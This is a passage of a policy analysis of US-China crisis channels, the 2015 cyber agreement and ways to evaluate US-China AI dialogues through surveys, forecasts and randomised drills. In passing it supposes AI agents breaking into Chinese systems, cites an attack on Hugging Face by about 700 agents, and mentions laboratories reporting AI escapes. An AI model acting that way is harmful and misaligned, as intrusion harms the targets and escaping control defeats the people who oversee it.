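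US and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication. China's defence ministry called it the group's fourth meeting. The officials were fairly junior. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a Pentagon director for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel represented the two sides, and that the restored defence line has been used little.

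The main agreement still unsigned is a memorandum on preventing and handling military crises. Chinese state television announced on 26 September that China and the United States would sign it as soon as possible, according to Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026). Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, reports that the Chinese side proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover. In early December The Korea Times carried a report that progress had been slow. Until the two countries sign a broader agreement, their existing talks are much better suited to near-collisions than to a confrontation over Taiwan or a nuclear alert.

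### The 2015 cyber agreement

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments. *Redline Drawn* (2016), published nine months later by the American security company FireEye, has the best public data on what Chinese hackers did before and after the agreement. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served its interests, and records 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations.

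FireEye counted more than 70 active intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90 percent and said China appeared to be keeping the promise it made in the 2015 agreement. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

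| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | A security report exposes a hacking unit of the Chinese army |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese officers with hacking |
| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions on hackers |
| September 2015 | The press reports that sanctions on Chinese companies are being prepared; intrusions drop again before Xi's visit; the presidents reach their agreement |
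| December 2015 | Xi reorganises the army and centralises its hacking units |
| May 2016 | FireEye counts fewer than five active intrusions |

FireEye attributes the fall to public exposure, American pressure, and Xi's army reforms and anti-corruption campaign, which curbed hacking for private profit. The criminal charges fit the timing best because they came just before the decline started. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, also credited the threat of sanctions, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. The agreement cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped to keep it going. It may also have resulted from the same pressure, since Xi had good reason to promise what his government was already beginning to do.

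FireEye's numbers are also limited because it sees mostly its own customers and can't tell a hacker who has become quieter from one who has stopped. The blogger Marcy Wheeler noted on emptywheel (2016) that the latest figures could rise as companies discovered old break-ins. This would affect May 2016 most, because FireEye published in June. But even if it had found only a quarter of May's intrusions, the true number would be under 20, still far below 70. FireEye also had no commercial reason to invent a decline. According to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* (2016), it cut jobs that summer and lowered its revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. This was partly because its customers' break-ins had become smaller and quicker to clean up.

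A fall in break-ins does not prove compliance, because the agreement banned only the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. FireEye describes groups that installed backdoors at American companies in 2016 but were not seen taking anything, and others that collected data on navigation software, which could help an army or a business. At the time, an Obama administration official would not say that China was fully complying.

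FireEye's data end in May 2016, and later events suggest that the calm was partial or temporary. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies and their clients, and American officials said they were concerned it violated the 2015 commitments. In May 2023 Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese state group it calls Volt Typhoon had entered American infrastructure networks, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies and spied on officials' communications. The 2015 agreement did not forbid either operation, since neither targeted trade secrets. Chinese hacking could therefore have become more dangerous to the United States even if China largely kept Xi's promise.

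### What separates the cases

| Arrangement | Can the other side see compliance? | Routine use | Who can answer | In bad times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Only whether an answer comes | Hourly tests, few real messages | The leaders | Used during the 1967 war |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes, from the next ship | Attachés, yearly reviews | Admirals, on naval conduct | Met in 1980, lapsed after 2013 |
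| Risk-reduction centres | Partly, as with missile launches | Thousands of messages a year under New START | Duty officers, who pass messages on | Open after 2022 with less to carry |
| US-China maritime talks | Yes, but they dispute which patrols are lawful | Two meetings a year | Working-level officers | Suspended from August 2022 to April 2024 |
| US-China defence line | Only whether an answer comes | Little | Senior officials, if leaders allow it | China refused a call in 2023 |
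| 2015 cyber agreement | Barely, because purpose is hidden | Occasional talks between ministers | Ministers | American accusations by 2018 |

The Incidents at Sea Agreement has the strongest case for having changed behaviour, probably partly because its rules are the easiest to check. A captain who knows that the other ship is filming has a reason to be careful, and an admiral with a photograph can make a complaint that is hard to deny. The number of incidents was also low after the cyber agreement, but nobody could link this to the promise. A break-in by an AI agent is more like the cyber case than an encounter between two ships in plain view.

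Routine use seems to help keep a channel open, but it isn't always enough. The US-Russian risk-reduction centres kept working when the generals stopped talking, but Beijing dropped its regular maritime talks with the US Navy within days of Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan. The difference may be what each side stood to lose. Moscow and Washington each wanted to know about the other's missiles, and either could expect to stop receiving notices if it stopped sending them. China may have thought that the Americans needed the maritime talks more than it did.

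The hotline had the most authority and the centres had almost none, so they suited different tasks. A duty officer at a centre can pass on a notice about a rocket in minutes, but only Johnson himself could answer a Soviet threat to intervene in Syria. Even Kosygin's authority did not help during the eight hours when his government was undecided.

### Suspension as leverage

American officials tend to think that Beijing breaks off military talks to put pressure on Washington. The timing supports this view. China suspended the talks during a dispute about Taiwan, refused Austin's call during the balloon dispute, and brought sanctions into the argument about Li. Washington wanted the contacts enough to keep asking for them in public, so withholding them was an easy way for Beijing to show displeasure.

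China objects that safety talks make dangerous American operations safer to continue. If fear of a collision keeps some American aircraft away, the reasoning goes, removing that fear will bring them back. The Boston Globe article says Beijing believes such consultations legitimize foreign forces intruding on its sovereignty. At talks in May 2026, the Chinese navy agreed that communication helps to avoid miscalculation but restated its opposition to "close-in reconnaissance", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026).

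The strength of this argument depends on numbers that neither side has published. Suppose the United States flew 1,000 patrols a year and one in 100 led to a dangerous encounter, for a total of ten. If talks halved the danger of each patrol and the Americans then flew 20 percent more, 1,200 patrols would lead to six dangerous encounters. The total would exceed ten only if the number of patrols more than doubled. Beijing might still prefer to have no talks, because it objects to the patrols themselves and would see 200 more of them. The Chinese position makes sense as a way to discourage surveillance, but it is a poor argument about preventing accidents.

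Suspension does not seem to have worked well for either purpose. The Boston Globe article describes the two forces operating closer together and more often while the channels were suspended. The Pentagon's count of intercepts does not show whether the suspension made encounters more dangerous, because it also covers many months before August 2022. If China meant the pause as leverage, it is hard to identify what it gained. Washington did not publicly give up its patrols or change its policy on Taiwan to get the talks back. By the time Biden and Xi agreed to resume them, China had also dismissed Li, which removed the dispute over the sanctions.

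China's behaviour since then fits neither argument neatly. It has attended safety talks twice a year since 2024 and proposed a new crisis memorandum, which it would not have done if it believed the talks mainly helped American spies. The Chinese navy also hosted the Americans in Shanghai in the same week of November 2026 that Washington tightened its chip controls, three days before the presidents met. If China valued the talks only as leverage, it might have suspended them again then. The memorandum is still pending because three parts of the American government have not agreed on what it should say.

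## Testing whether AI dialogues have reduced misperception or escalation

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US-China AI dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, among other aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether officials met, but to learn whether those officials now misunderstand each other less, a researcher would have to measure what they believed before and after the talks.

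### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Evidence for it | Why the next outcome may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | Dates and lists of delegates | Delegates can read out prepared statements |
| Shared vocabulary | Both sides classify the same cases alike | People can agree on what an "incident" is and still blame the wrong country for one |
| More accurate beliefs | Better predictions of what the rival will do | Leaders may ignore what their officials have learned |
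| Changed conduct | A government keeps a promise it was tempted to break | The new conduct may not matter in a crisis |
| Crises avoided | Records of leaders who held back because of a message | This is the final aim |

The outcomes need not come in this order. A pilot can obey a new safety rule without understanding the other air force any better. More accurate beliefs can also make a government more hostile, if it learns that its rival is further ahead than it thought.

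One side's only goal may even be to keep meeting. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen told Reuters that China's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). If Kuo is right, a long series of meetings shows that China succeeded in delaying, but is weak evidence of whether the two sides understand each other.

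### Why calm after a meeting proves little

Governments choose when to talk, so periods with talks also differ in other ways from periods without them. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, listed all 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014 and compared them with the wars in which either country fought. They conclude that conflicts prompted the summits but that the summits did not help manage the conflicts. Their count is crude because it gives a ten-minute conversation between Obama and Putin the same weight as three days of talks in Tehran. The list of wars also leaves out any war that a summit prevented.

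Earlier scholars had expected the opposite, that leaders meet when relations are good. Johan Galtung argued in 1964 that opponents met least when the Cold War blocs were most divided. But, as Druckman and Wallensteen point out, he ended the most divided period in May 1955, two months before a major summit, so his result partly reflects his choice of dates. Two later scholars examined 124 meetings and found no link between their frequency and military spending or the intensity of conflict.

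Talks look more effective than they are if governments start them when relations are already improving, and less effective if governments start them in response to trouble. However, if talks begin after an exceptionally bad year, the next year will probably be calmer even if the talks have no effect.

Official AI talks have depended on how well the two presidents were getting on, while unofficial ones grew during a political freeze. China Focus argues that research cooperation intensified in 2025, just as official cooperation on AI governance broke down. Someone who only counted meetings might therefore conclude that unofficial talks had made relations worse.

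Beliefs can also converge without official contact. In September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) pointed to signs that both governments were taking AI safety more seriously, including two American orders in June and a speech by Xi in July, although they had not held official talks on AI for more than two years. More capable models and a series of accidents probably explain the change better than diplomacy does. If a dialogue had been running, its organisers could easily have claimed the credit. Xiao adds that strategic mistrust between the two countries grew over the same period.

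Much of the favourable evidence is testimony. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They may well be right, but officials cannot easily tell how much of what they learn from a rival was revealed on purpose. Secrecy can also hide successes. If a delegate's briefing stopped a minister from making a false accusation, neither government would have much reason to publicise it.

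Crises that are avoided usually leave no public record. American forces nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship in spring 2026, and this is publicly known only because four people told CNN. Without their accounts, a researcher would have recorded those months as quiet.

### Experiments on seeing the rival's point of view

Taking a rival's perspective can make people favour escalation, although many arguments for dialogue assume it makes them less hostile. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this in 2024 with matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Both groups reasoned in ways that fit the security dilemma, the Chinese more strongly. Respondents who took the other side's perspective changed their policy preferences, often in favour of escalation, and the direction depended on what they already believed about the adversary. Presumably, people who already think the rival is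 aggressive expect an attack when they imagine its next move.

Other experiments are only slightly more encouraging. Bell and Quek prompted people to think about four things that ought to calm fears between the United States and China: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade, nuclear deterrence, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a study of nearly 5,000 Americans, taking the perspective of China or India made people more cooperative only if they had certain party leanings.

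These studies measure what people want their government to do, not whether they understand the rival. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, measured understanding directly in an experiment with 839 people in the United States. Half rated nine kinds of harm to explain why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them. The other half guessed the ratings that people worried about the issue would give. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of plausible real answers, and compared the guesses with 500 sets of random ones.

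People who shared the worry guessed better than chance. Those who did not share it landed within the range less often than random guesses did, although when they missed, they missed by less. They had evidently tried, but with the wrong idea of the other person. An American official who thinks China's fear of containment is baseless may have the same difficulty working out exactly what Beijing fears. However, the experiment was about domestic politics, and the guessers could not ask anyone questions.

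That chance is the main thing a dialogue adds. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of psychological research for the US Army War College, warns that imagining a competitor's view can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel threatened. Abbe instead recommends "perspective seeking", or systematically looking for information that could disprove one's assumptions. The experiments are therefore a good reason to distrust empathy as a remedy, but they do not show that conversations between specialists fail.

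A delegate who learns something still has to convince colleagues at home. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and three co-authors found that groups initially judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when given new information. Committees in Washington and Beijing may therefore react less to a delegation's report than the delegates reacted to the talks.

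Surveys of ordinary citizens are useful evidence about officials, although critics often object that they reveal little. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that scholars exaggerate the difference between the two groups. However, survey respondents do not have to act on their answers, for example by ordering a warship to turn back.

### Summits, photographs and wargames

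Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, draws on neuroscience to argue that leaders who meet in person can read each other's intentions better, which makes cooperation more likely. This is a theory of how meetings could work, and most of the available studies don't measure whether leaders understand each other better or cooperate more. For example, fp21's *Does UNGA Matter?*, a review of research on in-person diplomacy, describes a study of how 86 high-level visits by 15 leaders from nine countries affected public opinion.

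Plithides (2021), in *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict*, also studied the public. In late 2020, Americans read a report on the 2018 summit between Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un. Some saw a photograph of the two men together, and others saw it with Trump cropped out. Among those who saw both men, the equivalent of 77 percent showed less fear, more hope or more trust, and the equivalent of 51 percent became less belligerent in their policy preferences or in how they explained the two countries' military behaviour.

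These percentages each combine several results, and Plithides does not give the number of respondents or the size of each effect, so they are hard to compare with other findings. They also measure mood, and because the summit produced no concrete change in policy, Americans who felt less afraid of North Korea afterwards were not necessarily better informed about it. Plithides also warns that photographs of a hostile encounter could increase tension.

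Wargames come closer to real crisis decisions. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), experts played advisers to the American president in a fictional crisis with China. They made two sets of decisions, the first including rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Players completed surveys before and after the game, but the questions covered their expertise, age, gender and education. Questions about China's intentions and capabilities in both surveys would have let the researchers measure whether the crisis changed players' views of them.

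*Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-hour game for people with nuclear and cyber expertise, in which researchers varied parts of the scenario to study how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems affect the risk of nuclear war. The researchers invented the countries because players tend to caricature real ones. This made the results easier to analyse but the setting less realistic. Neither game tested a hotline, but researchers could do so by giving a working one to half of the teams, chosen at random.

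Language models could make such tests much cheaper. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put models in charge of fictional nuclear powers, suggests that once researchers know where the models do and do not reason like people, they could use thousands of simulated crises to study questions such as how governments should communicate. Such simulations would be a sensible way to discard badly worded incident notices before officials try them, although they cannot show that a real leader would believe a well-worded one.

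### What the AI dialogues have to show

| Outcome | Official talks | Unofficial talks |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held | Two rounds, and a third that neither side has confirmed | At least 12 rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua, and five scientists' meetings |
| Shared vocabulary | Very little | Two glossaries with matching terms |
| More accurate beliefs | Nobody has measured them | Participants report some, but nobody has measured them |
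| Changed conduct | No clear case | No case that anyone has traced |
| Crises avoided | None known | None known |

The unofficial talks have done better on vocabulary. The two governments still use different names for the technology, and neither has published a definition of an incident. China Focus says the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary lets the two sides communicate accurately about the same things. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked whether Americans and Chinese who use the glossary classify cases the same way.

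No published study appears to have measured what each side believes about the other's AI both before and after any of these dialogues. The closest evidence is the memos that delegates wrote before the early Brookings-Tsinghua rounds, but they record only views held beforehand. Surveys in both countries are possible, since Swaine, Odell and colleagues (2013) ran one on security with a Chinese partner organisation. It found little strategic trust, but low trust does not show that either side's beliefs are inaccurate, because a government can be right to distrust a rival.

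The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons looks like the best evidence of changed conduct, but MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country had already decided to keep humans in control for its own reasons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce the policy, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. If so, the statement shows that they could agree on wording, but not whether either armed force behaves differently.

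Conduct outside the AI talks has not softened much either. The November chip restrictions took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing has learned to keep its trade promises step by step, and AsiaOne reports that this gives Beijing leverage. If China treats promises about AI the same way, a half-built incident channel could be a bargaining tactic, so an evaluator should not assume bad faith or ordinary delay.

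### Why a few quiet years prove little

Suppose serious AI crises between the two countries occur at an average rate of 0.5 a year, independently of one another. The probability of none in t years is

e^(−0.5t),

which is 22 percent for three years and 5 percent for six. Three quiet years would therefore be unremarkable even if the dialogue had no effect at all. The next table compares this with a dialogue that halves the rate to 0.25 a year. The last column is for a reader who began by giving the two possibilities equal odds.

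| Quiet years | Chance if the dialogue has no effect | Chance if it halves the rate | Revised belief that it halves the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 percent | 47 percent | 68 percent |
| 6 | 5 percent | 22 percent | 82 percent |
| 10 | 0.7 percent | 8 percent | 92 percent |

Each year without a crisis adds a little evidence that a dialogue has reduced risk, but it cannot show whether the dialogue or something else made the period calmer. A single crisis is also weak evidence that the dialogue failed, because even if the dialogue halved the risk, there would still be a 78 percent chance of at least one crisis within six years.

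The rate of 0.5 a year is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a conflict. If the true rate were 0.2 a year, the chance of three quiet years even if the dialogues had no effect would rise to 55 percent. Crises also tend to cluster, because one dispute over Taiwan could cause several, which makes long quiet periods even more likely.

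Researchers can detect a change much sooner when events are frequent. Suppose AI agents in the United States broke into 400 Chinese computer systems one year and 300 the next. If the break-ins were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, a difference that large would occur in far fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. Real break-ins are not always independent. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, for example, and a researcher would have to decide whether to count that as one event.

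Even a clear fall in break-ins would have several possible causes. Laboratories might have built better test environments, or companies might have stopped reporting break-ins. A comparison with a country outside the dialogue would help. If break-ins in India also fell by a quarter, better test environments would be a more likely explanation than talks with Beijing.

### An evaluation that both governments could accept

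Before a round of talks, officials in each country could answer the same questions about the other's AI, then answer them again six months later. Questions such as whether the other government requires laboratories to report escapes, and how soon, would work because someone can check the answers. Each government could survey its own officials and publish only the average scores, so that neither would learn exactly what the other did not know.

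The survey also needs officials who did not attend, because everyone may learn more about a rival from six months of news. Where a working group has more qualified candidates than seats, the organisers could draw lots to decide who attends in the first year and who in the second. This would not work for Bessent or He Lifeng, but it could for engineers and mid-level officials. The survey should also include officials who only read the delegates' reports, to find out whether they learn from the dialogue too.

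Small numbers limit what such a survey can detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, two groups of n people need an average difference of about

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations. The Brookings-Tsinghua rounds bring together nearly 40 experts, or perhaps 20 from each country. With 20 attending and 20 not, the difference would have to be about 0.89 standard deviations, which means that the average participant would outscore roughly 81 percent of the comparison group. One round is unlikely to teach people that much. With 100 in each group, a difference of 0.4 would be enough, so evaluators should pool results from several rounds.

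Predictions would test understanding better than factual questions, which officials can look up. An official might forecast whether the Chinese desk will acknowledge the next test message within ten minutes, or whether CAISI will publish an evaluation by June. An independent panel, perhaps in Singapore, would choose the questions and rule on the outcomes. It could use the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

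where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Chinese officials may hesitate to record an answer that contradicts their government's line, so the panel should receive forecasts without names.

Drills can test whether an incident channel changes how officials respond to a crisis. Suppose 40 teams of officials face the same ambiguous break-in, and 20 of them, chosen by lot, can use the channel. If 12 teams without the channel order retaliation and only 4 teams with it do, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time if the channel had no effect. With only 20 teams in all and the same proportions, it would arise by chance 17 percent of the time, so a few exercises would not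 be enough to show that the channel works. Evaluators should also time each decision, because a channel that only delays retaliation by two hours may still give someone the chance to find the mistake.

For real incidents, both desks should record when each message arrived and what officials believed just before and after reading it. They could seal these logs and give the Singapore panel a digital fingerprint of each file, which would expose any later editing. The two governments should agree in advance on a date to open all the logs, perhaps ten years later, because otherwise each would release only its successes. The logs could show that a leader had been ready to retaliate and then changed course, though they could not prove that a war would have followed without the message.

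American officials could start much of this without Beijing. They could forecast Chinese conduct before each round of talks, score the forecasts afterwards and compare delegates' accuracy with that of colleagues who stayed at home. The results would show whether the talks were making American officials better at predicting China, though not what Chinese officials believe.

### How a dialogue could make things worse

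The same forecasts could reveal false reassurance. Suppose China makes 20 verifiable promises and keeps 12, or 60 percent. If Americans who attended the talks had given each promise an average 80 percent chance of being kept, and those who didn't attend had given 65 percent, the attendees would have been more trusting but less accurate. A survey that measured only trust would have made the talks look successful.

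Deliberate deception is harder to catch, and scientists can take part in it. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Soviet scientists supported this by claiming that the victims had intestinal anthrax. The true cause stayed secret until the 1990s. An American who had met those scientists at several friendly conferences might have been more inclined to believe them.

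In a quarter of the drills, chosen at random, the message should therefore falsely describe an attack as an accident. The evaluators could then compare how often the channel prevented needless retaliation with how often it led a team to leave an attacker inside a power grid. Teams that believe every message would do very well in the honest drills but badly in these. If delegates do worse than their colleagues at home at both forecasting and handling false messages for two years in a row, the governments should redesign the talks or stop them, even if everyone who attends finds them useful.
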